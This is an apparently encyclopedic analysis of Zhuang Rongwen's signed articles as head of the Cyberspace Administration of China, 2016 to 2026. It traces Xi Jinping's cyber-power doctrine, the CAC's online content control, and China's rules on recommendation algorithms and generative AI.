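# Zhuang Rongwen's articles on Xi Jinping's thought on cyberspace and AI governance

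## Zhuang Rongwen, the Party press and the idea of a cyber power

Zhuang Rongwen (庄荣文, born 1961) has been director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) since August 2018. The agency censors the Chinese internet, oversees the protection of personal data and regulates public AI services. Zhuang also publishes long articles under his own name in Chinese Communist Party newspapers and journals, explaining Party general secretary Xi Jinping's ideas about the internet and telling officials how to act on them. The articles run from one in People's Daily in July 2016, when he was a deputy director, to one in the Party journal Qiushi on 1 December 2026. Over that decade, AI became one of their main subjects, both as a source of economic growth and as a danger to order and opinion online.

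### The director and his office

Zhuang comes from Quanzhou in Fujian province. The Indian think tank CCAS noted in *Leadership Appointments* that he started out in Fujian as an engineer and economic planner and worked there under Xi, then a deputy Party chief of the province. He moved to the central government in 2010 and became a deputy director of the CAC in August 2015 and a deputy head of the Party's Central Propaganda Department in April 2018. Four months later he replaced Xu Lin as head of the CAC. According to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing names new internet watchdog as China keeps door closed*, Xi was then trying to shake up the propaganda and censorship apparatus. The Fujian connection suggests that Xi trusts Zhuang, but it is little evidence of Zhuang's own views.

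The CAC began in 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, a unit within the cabinet's information office, and it keeps that name in Chinese. In 2014 the leadership merged it with the office of a new Party group on cybersecurity and informatization (the spread of digital technology through the economy, government and society). Xi chaired the group, which became the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission in 2018. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, explains in *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) that the CAC is officially "a single institution with two nameplates". Its staff serve the commission under the Party nameplate and write rules, grant licences and impose fines under the state one.

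Official documents put the CAC's Party role before its state role. A 2018 cabinet notice placed it among the bodies directly under the Central Committee, and official texts give Zhuang's titles in a fixed order: deputy head of propaganda, director of the commission's office, then director of the state agency. The CAC used that order in December 2026 when it reposted Zhuang's Qiushi article, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026), whose title means roughly "Better serve the country and benefit the people through governance of the online ecosystem".

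Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, told Mercy Kuo (2023) in *In a League of Its Own* that running the commission's secretariat gives the CAC a direct line to the top leadership, and that the CAC both supplies the commission with information and carries out its decisions. Creemers still named Xi as the commission's chair in that November 2023 interview, though later press reports said Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, had taken over early that year. The CAC also regulates online content, a power it has stretched to cover algorithmic recommendation and AI-generated material, and enforces the law on personal information.

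It is also secretive. It does not publish its budget or internal structure, and when it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion in 2022, it withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Companies and foreign analysts therefore read its director's articles more closely than an ordinary minister's.

### The outlets and the signed article

Qiushi ("Seeking Truth") is the Central Committee's journal of theory and doctrine, mainly for officials and Party members who have to keep up with the current line. Triolo and Webster (2017), in *China's Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace*, attribute part of an article's authority to the journal's special status. People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, reaches a wider public. Study Times is published by the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and is written for them.

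Zhongguo Wangxin ("China Cyberspace") is the CAC's own magazine. Until 2022 its Chinese title was Wangluo Chuanbo ("internet communication"), and a notice in its July 2017 issue (*网络传播*, 2017) called it a guiding publication for cyberspace work nationwide. Its job was to publicise and interpret the leading group's intentions for people who manage, work in or study the internet. The China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese press, reported the new title in *Re-brand for Official Cyberspace Publication* (2022), when the CAC promised a "deeper study and application" of Xi Jinping Thought. The group's follow-up, *Re-branded CAC Journal Launches* (2022), calls the magazine a quarterly. That looks like a mistake, since Zhuang's article on international cooperation, *把握数智发展时代潮流 促进网络空间命运与共* (2026), appeared in that year's tenth issue.

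In all these outlets Zhuang writes what Chinese editors call a signed article (*shuming wenzhang*), one that appears under an official's name and full titles. It normally follows a speech or meeting. Zhuang's first Qiushi article as director, in September 2018, explained Xi's address to a national propaganda conference, and the one of December 2026 explains what Xi told a Politburo study session in November 2025. A signed article turns the leader's remarks into a programme of work and also serves as study material. A Beijing Institute of Technology reading list suggests that it ranks well above ordinary commentary and clearly below the leaders' own words. The institute's theory study guide for November 2023 (*11月份全校师生理论学习指南*) gave staff and students six compulsory texts, four covering speeches or meetings of Xi's and two covering speeches by other senior leaders. An article by Zhuang on Xi's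 cultural thought headed the optional list.

### Whose views?

Much of the wording in these articles is shared with other officials, so they shouldn't be read like an essay by a Western regulator. In July 2023 Zhao Hui, secretary-general of a national federation of internet associations, told Xinhua, the state news agency, for *以实际行动推动网信事业高质量发展*, that Xi's latest principles had raised the Party's grasp of the laws of cyberspace work to a new height. Zhuang said nearly the same about a different Xi speech in December 2026. Such praise is obligatory, so readers can't infer an official's private opinion from it.

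Staff probably draft much of the text of Zhuang's articles, though the evidence is circumstantial. The CAC has a policy research bureau, whose deputy head, Li Zhigao, told Xinhua that its work was to study Xi's thinking on cyber power and explain it to others. In September 2017 Qiushi printed a long exposition of the same doctrine under the byline of a CAC "Theoretical Studies Center Group", naming no individual author. It included the warning that a Party unable to get past the hurdle of the internet cannot stay in power for long. Nine years later, Zhuang quoted the same warning and attributed it to Xi. It is safest to treat the views in a signed article as the institution's, whoever wrote it.

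Officials writing in this genre cannot openly disagree with Xi, but they can criticise those below them. Zhuang complains in December 2026 that some platforms still care more about traffic than about responsibility, and other officials regularly scold local governments for neglecting various tasks. These complaints show where the CAC thinks its policy is failing.

Readers can also learn from the choices left to the drafter, such as the order of topics, the space each one gets, and which new phrases and numbers appear. DigiChina's editors read Zhuang's 2018 article, *China's New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online*, this way. They found most of its themes familiar but identified a call for a "people's war" over the online environment as relatively new. They also noted that Zhuang said almost nothing about cybersecurity or the digital economy, although the CAC dealt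 with both. Changes to lists are informative too. By December 2026, Zhuang's list of what his agency must govern had grown to include large models and AI agents.

It is harder to tell how well such texts predict policy. The CAC's own textbook on Xi's doctrine, published in July 2023, called for the state to collect and share more information about cyber threats. Five months later, the CAC issued draft rules that would require organisations to report security incidents. The textbook's apparent forecast repeated Xi's April 2018 call for the same information-sharing mechanisms in almost the same words. A reader in 2018 could have guessed the direction of policy but not the date of the rules.

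### Xi Jinping's "important thinking on cyber power"

The doctrine that Zhuang explains dates from February 2014, when Xi told the first meeting of the new leading group to "strive to build our country into a cyber power" (*wangluo qiangguo*). *习近平网络强国战略的四重维度论析*, by Yue Aiwu and Zhang Yin, treats this line as the first clear statement of the idea. China already had more internet users than any other country, but it depended on foreign technology and had little say in how the world ran the internet. In the terms of DigiChina's *Lexicon*, it was a *wangluo daguo*, a country big in cyberspace, and the leadership wanted it to become strong there as well. According to the China Media Project's *Strong Cyber Power*, Xi's solution combined domestic technology and a digital economy with firm ideological control of what people read.

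English has no settled equivalent for the phrase. DigiChina generally prefers "cyber superpower" because it conveys the scale of the ambition and the implied comparison with the United States. Its editors acknowledge that Chinese has a separate word for superpower, and that the Party attaches *qiangguo* to dozens of fields, including steel and football. *Translating Qiangguo into English*, written for the American Translators Association, favours "powerhouse" when a particular field is meant. "Cyber power" is more modest than "cyber superpower" but loses the contrast between big and strong. *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (Doshi, de La Bruyère and colleagues, 2021) finds that the Chinese phrase is in the title of almost every major speech Xi has given on network strategy to domestic audiences since 2014, but seldom appears in messages meant for foreigners. Articles in the Party press are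 therefore a better guide to the ambition than what Chinese diplomats say abroad.

The first full restatement came at a national conference on cybersecurity and informatization on 20 and 21 April 2018. The Party did not release Xi's speech, and DigiChina's *Xi Jinping's April 20 Speech* (2018) is a translation of Xinhua's summary. Xi credited the Party with creating a "strategic concept" of cyber power and listed its parts: propaganda and control of opinion online, protection of critical infrastructure, breakthroughs in core technology, the digital economy, cooperation between civilian and military developers, and reform of global internet governance. He also assigned roles in controlling the internet: Party committees lead, the government manages, companies carry out their responsibilities, society supervises and users discipline themselves. AI appears by name once in the summary, as one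 of several technologies to merge with the "real economy" of factories, farms and services.

By the next national conference, on 14 and 15 July 2023, the "strategic concept" had become Xi's "important thinking on cyber power". Xi sent written instructions, which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang conveyed to the meeting. They assigned the sector five missions:

- hold up the banner of Chinese socialism and rally the people
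- guard against risks and ensure security
- strengthen governance and benefit people's lives
- add momentum and promote development
- seek cooperation and mutual gain

They also laid down ten principles, known as the "ten upholds" because each begins with the verb *jianchi*, to uphold or persist in. In the order of Xinhua's English report, *Xi stresses advancing high-quality development of internet and information technology sector* (2023), they are:

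1. the Party's leadership over the internet
2. an internet that serves the people
3. a Chinese path of internet governance
4. coordination of development and security
5. "positive energy" (uplifting content that supports the Party's aims) as the general requirement, together with effective control and skilful use
6. a strong cybersecurity barrier
7. informatization as a driving force for development
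8. management, operation and use of the internet according to law
9. a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", Xi's formula for international internet governance
10. a loyal, clean and responsible workforce

Political work comes first in both lists. Development is fourth among the missions, and the principle on informatization is only seventh. The order is weak evidence of priorities, since Party documents open with the Party whatever their subject, but it fits the agency's origins in the propaganda system. The fifth principle has expanded since 2017, when the CAC's theorists gave it two parts, positive energy and keeping things under control. The 2023 version adds a third, making good use of the internet, which means officials should treat the internet as a tool of government as well as a threat.

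### Security, and what it is paired with

*General Secretary Xi Jinping's Introduction to Important Ideology Regarding China as a Cyber Powerhouse* (2023), a textbook the CAC published in July 2023, explains what the Party means by security. The English title comes from the translation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Chinese title calls the book an introduction to Xi's thinking. The fifth chapter cites Xi as saying that cybersecurity affects the security of politics, the economy, culture, society and the military. It starts with dangers that any Western agency would recognise, such as attacks on power grids and banks, stolen data and the build-up of cyber forces by other states. It then links the task to the Party congress of 2022, which called for the protection of state power, the political system and ideology.

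So the word covers both a hacked power station and a challenge to the Party's doctrine. Creemers told Kuo that the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 likewise treats undesirable content as a key cybersecurity risk, and that it confirmed the CAC as the main regulator of online content for that reason.

The authors give cybersecurity five characteristics. It is holistic because one weak point can bring down a whole system, and dynamic because weaknesses and methods of attack keep changing. It is open because a country cannot make itself safe by shutting its networks off from the world. It is relative because nobody can achieve absolute security and attackers often have the advantage. Finally, it is shared among government, companies, social organisations and users. The CAC can always find grounds for another inspection if no system is ever fully safe, and private companies owe the state their help and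 information if security is everyone's duty.

The CAC's texts always pair security with development, which Xi compares to two wings of one body or two wheels of one drive. They quote him as saying that security is the precondition for development and development the guarantee of security. They criticise local governments that spend eagerly on digital projects and neglect protection, but they object just as firmly to holding back development: "Failure to develop is the greatest insecurity". Officials must never refuse development on security grounds, they add, because problems that arise from informatization can be solved only by more informatization.

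The formula includes no rule for cases where the two aims conflict. Officials can cite one half to hold back a risky product or the other half to launch it. Repeating the formula therefore commits Zhuang to very little, and his articles are informative where he attaches specific duties, deadlines or penalties to one of the aims.

AI fits easily into this scheme, although in Xinhua's report neither the five missions nor the ten principles mention it by name. The textbook chapter places AI on both sides of the pair, listing it among the technologies whose spread increases the threat to data and quoting Xi's instruction that China should "vigorously cultivate" AI and other new technologies while using laws, regulations and standards to guide their application.

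## 2016 to 2022: digital growth and Party control of online opinion

### Informatization as a source of growth

The earliest of the articles is mostly about economics. On 28 July 2016 Zhuang, then a deputy director of the CAC, explained a new ten-year plan, the National Informatization Development Strategic Outline, in People's Daily. In *Drive Modernization With Informatization*, Zhuang (2016) argued that China had once been a great economic power but missed the industrial revolution and "took a beating", and that the information revolution offered a second chance. The United States, the European Union and Germany already had plans, and Zhuang warned that a country that advanced slowly would fall behind.

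Zhuang's economic argument started from the "new normal", the leadership's name for slower growth after the boom years. China needed a new source of growth, and Xi had said that the internet could play a large part. Zhuang reasoned that flows of information carry technology, capital, talent and materials along with them, so a well-connected economy uses its resources better. He thought informatization had become more than a tool and called it the "blood" of government, the economy and society.

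At the end of 2015 China already had 688 million internet users, the world's largest broadband network and an electronics and information industry worth 11.1 trillion yuan. But foreigners still controlled the core technologies, and Zhuang also complained of uneven development between regions and poor use of data. Three months earlier, in *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, Xi (2016) had likewise praised rapid progress and admitted to "a fair few shortcomings". The plan's goals for 2025 were advanced technology, developed industries, leading applications and invulnerable cybersecurity. Zhuang singled out microchips, basic software, high-end servers and smart hardware for the technical work, but he did not mention AI or algorithms.

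The article devotes little space to control of opinion, but it already contains the main slogans. Zhuang compared the internet to Ali Baba's treasure cave when people use it well and to Pandora's box when they misuse it. He wanted laws covering infrastructure, service providers, users and information. He also wanted to base governance of the online ecosystem on positive energy and control, a pairing he repeated almost unchanged in 2018.

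### The 2018 programme for online opinion

The Qiushi article of 16 September 2018 was Zhuang's first major statement as director. Its title came from an instruction in Xi's speech to the propaganda conference, which CCAS dates to 21 and 22 August. Xi repeated the instruction to a Politburo study session, in remarks that Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2019) reprinted for the secretaries of its student Party branches. He told officials to understand scientifically how information spreads online, get better at using and governing the internet, and turn this "biggest variable" into the biggest gain for the Party's cause.

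Zhuang began with the propaganda system's problems. The Party used to manage the media by controlling who could gather and edit the news, but this was no longer enough once smartphones and social media had given everyone "a microphone". Rival ideas reached the public without passing through the Party's theorists, and new media threatened the influence of the official press. Search engines and online encyclopedias, which mixed rumour and falsehood with knowledge, were overtaking teachers and printed books as sources of information. Online opinion formed suddenly and anonymously, and gathered momentum easily. Zhuang called the internet a "transmitter and amplifier" of all kinds of risks. He was also uneasy about social platforms, which held huge amounts of data on their users and were increasingly able to mobilise them.

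In the article's account, the danger comes from how the network distributes material as well as from the material itself. Because deleting individual posts would not be enough, much of the article is about managing distribution channels.

The press paid most attention to what Zhuang wanted to suppress. In DigiChina's translation, officials must promptly refute "mistaken online thinking trends", resolutely control harmful political information, and completely clean up rumours and terrorist videos. The harmful political information consists of:

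- distortions of the history of the Party, the nation or the military
- rejection of the Party's leadership or the socialist system
- attacks on the Party's line, principles and policies
- distortions of the ideas or image of Party leaders

Nectar Gan of the South China Morning Post, in an article that China Digital Times quoted in *CAC, Alibaba, Ex-Google Chiefs on China's Internet* (2018), described all of this as "wrong ideological trends". DigiChina's wording distinguishes mistaken lines of thought, which are to be answered, from material directed against the Party, which is to be controlled.

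Zhuang also told officials not to deal crudely with the public's correct opinions and suggestions, or even with "fierce criticism". They should accept constructive points, help people in difficulty and explain policies that people had misunderstood. However, he did not explain how to distinguish fierce criticism of a policy from an attack on it. Censors therefore have to decide for themselves, and a company that fears punishment for guessing wrong has a strong incentive to delete both.

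Besides suppression, Zhuang wanted propaganda that users would "love to see", planned from their point of view and with attention to user experience. It should work like spring rain, "silently moistening all things". He proposed to measure its success by how many people it reached, how many read it and how many clicked "like". In his "people's war", journalists from the official media were to become "Big Vs", the verified accounts with large followings, and ordinary users were to educate one another. Social media had broken the Party's hold on its audience, and Zhuang thought the Party could use the same platforms to win that audience back.

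### Companies and algorithms in the 2018 article

Zhuang made internet companies the "first line of defense" in content management. They had to deal with problems early and at the source, which in practice means policing their own users before the state needs to step in. He also proposed giving provincial cyberspace offices powers over content and linking the main platforms to a national command system for public opinion emergencies. Gan read this as a pledge to hold companies strictly responsible, although Zhuang named no penalties or deadlines.

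Companies still had reason to take Zhuang seriously. The Economist, in another article that China Digital Times quoted that week, recalled that the government had forced ByteDance to withdraw an app and that the company's founder had made a grovelling public apology. ByteDance's news service, Jinri Toutiao, was an extreme case of the problem Zhuang described. Qu and Shen's *Controlling hearts and minds* explains that the service relied on algorithms, not reporters or editors, to recommend articles. Propaganda officials could not control it in the usual way, by instructing an editor.

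Recommendation algorithms come up only once in the article. Under the slogan of "managing technology with technology", Zhuang called for research into "key management technologies" for personalised recommendation, short videos, live streaming and social media groups, treating them all as new things to bring under control. He wanted systems that would detect sensitive topics early and warn officials about them. He did not explain that recommendation algorithms typically use a person's past behaviour to choose what to show next, or say what was wrong with this.

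Xi addressed this more directly in the speech that Shanghai Jiao Tong University reprinted, saying that people used to look for information and now "information looks for people". He has also told officials to steer algorithms with mainstream values. Wan Xinrong (2024), a scholar of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, starts from that instruction and gives the reasoning that Zhuang left out. Wan traces information from the collection of user data, through rapid production and personalised distribution, to the feedback that shapes what users see next, and argues that algorithms work against official opinion along the way. Wan sees steering them as a matter of the power to lead, to manage and to set the terms of debate.

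Zhuang did not mention AI, although it was a well-known subject. The day after the article appeared, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that the market should decide how new industries such as AI develop. Ma was talking about AI as a business, and nothing in Zhuang's article suggests that the CAC yet saw it as a separate problem for propaganda.

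Gan called the article "an all-encompassing blueprint" for governing the Chinese internet, and noted how many of Xi's catchphrases it contained. The CCAS summary follows Gan's almost word for word, so it is not an independent reading. DigiChina's translators also called the programme ambitious. "All-encompassing" fits the propaganda programme, which extends from Party theory to live streaming and from provincial offices to audiences abroad. It doesn't fit the article's treatment of the agency's economic role, which had been the main subject in 2016 but had now almost disappeared.

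The subject changed with the occasion, as the 2016 article explained an economic plan and the 2018 article explained a speech on propaganda, so the change doesn't show that Zhuang had lost interest in growth. Zhuang (2023), in *Driving Chinese Modernization Through Informatization*, returned to the 2016 theme, still without naming AI.

### From articles to rules

Fifteen months after the Qiushi article, much of its programme became law. On 15 December 2019 Zhuang signed the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, which took effect on 1 March 2020. They make governance a shared task for government, companies, society and users, which roughly puts the idea of the "people's war" into law. Their stated aims include promoting positive energy and dealing with illegal and "bad" information. The Benton Institute's *China's New Internet-Censorship Rules Highlight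 Role of Algorithms* (2019) noted that the rules covered individuals as well as app and platform operators, and that they addressed the role of algorithms in recommending content.

Zhuang returned to the subject of national strength in a 2021 Qiushi article. The South China Morning Post's *China’s internet was hailed as a path to democracy* quotes his description of a future China with "advanced technologies, a developed internet industry and indestructible cybersecurity". This is close to the 2025 goal in his 2016 article, though the newspaper gives 2035 as the date for becoming a cyber power. He also added two qualities that were not in the earlier formula, skill at both "attack and defence" and a strong capacity to govern the internet. Zhuang treats technology as a source of state power, and he now counts the ability to control it as part of a country's strength.

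His next article, on the front page of Study Times on 27 October 2021, dealt with the behaviour of internet users. On 14 September, the general offices of the Central Committee and the cabinet had issued opinions on building a "civilised" internet. Under these opinions, a civilised internet is polite and also spreads the Party's doctrine. Their first goal is to strengthen the guiding position of Marxism online, followed by better morals, better-educated young users and more responsible platforms.

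According to Reuters' *China to step up efforts to build 'civilised internet'* (2021), Zhuang argued in his article that China, with more than a billion people online, could not become a modern socialist country without a "civilised" internet. He said the Party should use the network to let its theories "fly into the homes of ordinary people". He also wanted more publicity for good role models, guidance for young people against habits such as cyberbullying, and more self-discipline from internet firms. As in 2018, he treated technology as both a channel for propaganda and a place where people behave badly, but his tone was closer to moral education than to war.

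Reuters's account of the article does not mention AI or algorithms. A short news report could easily leave out a passing reference, but the timing is still striking because the CAC was then writing China's first general rules on recommendation algorithms. It had published a draft on 27 August, which DigiChina translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). The CAC and eight other agencies had also issued a policy document on algorithms, which DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021) describes as emphasizing business responsibility and the party-state's priorities. For a company trying to predict the CAC's next steps in 2021, the draft rules were a better guide than the director's article.

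The CAC approved the final text of the algorithm rules on 16 November 2021. Three days later Xi wrote a letter about online civility. In *Build a Better Cyberspace*, Xi (2023) asks officials to coordinate development with governance and calls on platforms, social organisations and users to join in, but does not say how any of them should treat algorithms. The rules gave those details. Zhuang and the heads of the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator issued them on 31 December 2021, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022.

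Two changes from the draft to the final version affected the CAC's later work on AI. The three other agencies gained a formal role in enforcement, though the CAC kept "overall coordination", as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* shows. A new article required providers of algorithmic news services to hold a licence and banned using algorithms to generate fake news. The rules also introduced filing (*bei'an*), which requires providers to register their algorithms with the CAC if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise society. Zhuang had worried in 2018 about social media's power to do both.

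The rules were also broader than their title suggests. Their definition of algorithmic recommendation lists "generative and synthetic" technology first, ahead of personalised feeds. So when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the CAC already had rules that covered algorithms for generating content, and a register for them.

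## 2023 to 2025: generative AI enters the articles

Zhuang's regulations covered generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, before his articles did. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, he signed China's first rules written for such services. His known remarks on the subject over the next two years come mostly from interviews and speeches, and they closely follow the wording of Xi and the Central Committee.

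### Modernization without AI

In Qiushi's fifth issue of 2023, Zhuang explained how informatization should drive "Chinese modernization", a theme of the October 2022 Party congress. He took the core of the argument from Xi. Western countries industrialised, built cities, modernised their farming and digitised one after another, over more than 200 years. China started late and has to do all four at once, and informatization can speed up the other three. As evidence of progress, Zhuang cited the digital economy's growth from 11 trillion yuan in 2012 to 45.5 trillion in 2021.

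He wanted China to coordinate its computing infrastructure, make breakthroughs in core technologies and bring digital technology into the real economy faster. All of this bears on AI, but he doesn't name it in the English edition, where his closest reference is a call for smart cities and "intelligent" public services. The omission isn't good evidence that the CAC was ignoring the technology, because he was explaining a congress that met before ChatGPT existed. The agency had already published draft rules on generative AI for comment when the English edition came out on 5 May.

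The article did contain formulas that others later applied to AI. Zhuang listed six relationships that officials must balance, including efficiency and fairness, and vitality and order. On vitality and order, he told them to release the innovative potential of companies and users while ensuring "both development and security". Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian (2025), political scientists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and its university, based their proposal for the "smart regulation" of generative AI, *生成式人工智能的智慧监管*, on these two pairs and on development and security.

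### The Interim Measures

The rules were much more specific. Zhuang and the heads of six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, which took effect on 15 August. According to China Daily's *Rise of AI presents dual challenges on security front* (2024), the measures are meant to safeguard national security, protect people's rights and promote the technology.

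The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. This includes companies that supply a model to other businesses through a programming interface, if the public ends up using it. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. A bank can run a model for its own staff without following these rules, but must follow them if it puts the same model in a customer app.

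Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and bans them from generating material that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image or promotes separatism. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false and harmful information. Much of this list appeared in earlier internet rules. The article also requires providers to prevent discrimination when they choose training data and design their algorithms, and to respect intellectual property.

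The Measures also make providers legally responsible as the producers of the content their systems generate, whereas the internet companies that Zhuang called the "first line of defense" in 2018 policed what their users posted. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report it to the authorities. Services that meet the public-opinion test of the 2021 algorithm rules must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms.

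The clauses on innovation are weaker. The Measures give development and security equal weight, encourage the use of generative AI across industries, and support independent Chinese work on algorithms, software frameworks and chips, along with shared computing power and public stores of training data. But they set no budget or deadline. Companies gained more from changes to the April draft, which had covered research and development as well as services to the public. The final text drops research and development from its scope. The draft had also required generated content to be "true and accurate", while the final text calls for effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable, which is more achievable for language models because they can invent facts.

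In the week before the Measures took effect, officials and experts from outside the CAC also argued that China had to balance the development and security of generative AI, according to *Experts stress generative AI security* (Ma, 2023). They included the head of the industry ministry's cybersecurity administration.

### What the July 2024 plenum asked for

The next instruction came from the Central Committee, which adopted a long decision on reform at its Third Plenum in July 2024. The decision called for establishing "an AI safety regulatory system". China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) took this as a sign that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda. It noted that Politburo members and prominent Chinese scientists had acknowledged in the preceding months that AI could transform the economy but might also have disastrous effects on humanity. Commentators found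 few specifics in the decision as a whole.

It is unclear from the clause which dangers the Party had in mind. The Party's idea of security was already broad, and the Chinese word for it, *anquan*, also means "safety", so the clause can cover a model that escapes human control. The clause is in the decision's chapter on national security, in a passage on public safety that also covers industrial accidents, food and medicines, and biological hazards. In a separate chapter on culture, the Central Committee called for better mechanisms to develop and manage generative AI, directly after calling for news and online opinion to be managed as one system. The CAC had a claim to both tasks, but managing generative AI was much closer to its traditional work.

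Zhuang applied the new line in an interview with Xinhua on 12 August 2024, which China Daily (2024) carried. He said the public could use more than 190 registered generative AI models, which had over 600 million registered users. He cited the figures as proof of "orderly" growth and promised to promote the industry, its technology and its security together. The user count may include the same person several times, and neither figure measures how safe the services were.

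The plenum had also called for a "systemic transformation" of the official media, and Zhuang presented AI as part of this. At an internet media forum in Nanning in March 2025, he told editors that AI was reshaping their industry and they should use it to make communication more personalised, interactive and suited to context. He still insisted that content was "king", according to *Internet media called on to swiftly adapt to digitalization trends* (Zhang, 2025). Alongside the forum, the organisers held a conference on using AI to create "positive content".

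In 2018 Zhuang treated personalised recommendation as something to control. By 2025 he wanted the Party's own media to personalise their output too, and AI was a cheaper way to make the user-friendly propaganda he had already asked for.

### Xi's instructions of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI, its first on the subject since October 2018. These sessions take place roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures, in this case Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, and then Xi speaks. Xinhua published a summary of Xi's remarks, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

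Xi's first demand was self-reliance. He wanted China to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software and to build a system of AI hardware and software that it controls. He admitted that the country still had "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and key core technologies. The Georgetown translation omits this admission, so its readers can't tell which gaps Xi meant by his call to "face up to the gaps." The admission appears in both the Chinese and the English of CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*.

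He was more confident about applications because China had plentiful data, a complete range of industries and a huge market. Xi wanted companies to lead in turning research into products, and the state to help through tax policy, government purchasing, intellectual property rules and AI education at every level.

Only one of the six paragraphs on Xi's speech deals mainly with risk. In it, Xi called both the opportunities and the dangers of AI unprecedented, and asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for particular uses and ethical standards. He also wanted systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, so that AI would stay "safe, reliable and controllable". This approach resembles how governments handle epidemics or industrial accidents more than how the CAC usually handles online speech. Xinhua's summary does not mention propaganda,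 public opinion or socialist values.

Zhuang could therefore decide how far to connect Xi's remarks with his own agency's concerns. In October 2025 the Central Committee's recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan repeated almost word for word the list of laws, policies, application rules and ethical standards that Xi had requested. They also called for AI to spread through every industry.

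### Zhongguo Wangxin and People's Daily, autumn 2025

Zhuang's signed article in the tenth 2025 issue of Zhongguo Wangxin marked ten years of Xi's idea of a "community with a shared future in cyberspace". Xi proposed it in 2015 at the World Internet Conference, an annual event that China hosts in Wuzhen and that Zhuang now chairs. Zhuang argued that the future of cyberspace should be in the hands of all nations and wanted "multilateral" governance of the internet, in which governments set the rules together. Western governments have generally preferred arrangements that also give companies, engineers and civil society a formal role.

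According to China Daily's *Xi champions shared future in cyberspace* (2025), Zhuang wrote that the idea approaches the internet from the standpoint of humanity's future and offers guidance for its secure, stable and prosperous development. The newspaper added a good deal of background on AI, including China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern the technology, and a recent amendment to the Cybersecurity Law to deal with AI. It also reported that Xi had expressed hope for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a summit in South Korea days earlier.

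Those passages show that the state press was already presenting AI as the newest reason for Xi's ten-year-old idea, but none of them comes from Zhuang, so they don't show when he adopted that argument. His article on the same theme a year later is much clearer evidence. In it, he called AI a key force in reshaping the world economy and cited a speech Xi had given at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that July.

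In an interview with People's Daily (2025) on 2 December 2025, Zhuang discussed the achievements of the previous five years and the Central Committee's plans for the next five. His answers read like a signed article, with numbered points and the usual tributes to Xi. Interviews of this kind are usually prepared texts.

Zhuang put online opinion first in his review of 2021 to 2025, describing more than 100 major online propaganda efforts a year and the Qinglang campaigns, in which the CAC removed 814 million items in four years. Growth came second. He listed progress in integrated circuits, basic software, 6G mobile networks, quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces, and noted that the number of internet users had risen from 989 million at the end of 2020 to 1.123 billion in June 2025. The third achievement was security, which covered a national system for spotting an attack in one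 place and defending against it everywhere, better protection of critical infrastructure, and controls on sending data abroad.

AI appears only once in these three points, in half a sentence on security: "artificial intelligence security governance has been continuously deepened". It is missing from the list of technologies under growth, although Chinese companies had released some of the world's most widely used open models that year and Xi had told the Politburo that China's AI had advanced by leaps. It is also missing from the part on online opinion, although the CAC had run a Qinglang campaign against the misuse of AI that spring.

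The division of work within the government may explain some of this. Other bodies, such as the planning commission and the industry ministry, lead on AI as an industry, and a CAC director reviewing his own record would naturally claim credit for the part he regulates. But Zhuang claimed credit for chips and quantum technology, which his agency doesn't run either. It seems more likely that the drafters kept a standard list of technologies from before the AI boom and added AI where the CAC had new powers.

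### Zhuang and his deputy

Three months before the interview, Wang Jingtao, one of Zhuang's deputies, published an article on the same doctrine in the September 2025 issue of the magazine New Security. Wang explained how the plenum's demand for a modern national security system applied to networks. Comparing Wang (2025) with Zhuang helps to separate the agency's common vocabulary from anything that might be Zhuang's own.

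| Phrase | Wang, September 2025 | Zhuang |
|---|---|---|
| A Party that can't clear the hurdle of the internet can't govern for long | Quotes it from Xi | Paraphrases it in Qiushi in 2023 and quotes it from Xi in People's Daily in June 2026 |
| Without cybersecurity there is no national security | Quotes it from Xi | Quotes it from Xi in June 2026, with a second half about informatization |
| The national cybersecurity barrier | Quotes it from Xi's instructions of July 2023 | Uses it without attribution in the December 2025 interview |
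| An AI safety regulatory system | Quotes it from the 2024 plenum | Speaks of "AI security governance" in the interview |

Zhuang did not coin any of these phrases. The third is also the title of the cybersecurity chapter in the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2023 textbook, so officials had been studying it for two years. In the last row, both men use *anquan*, which translators rendered as "safety" in one case and "security" in the other.

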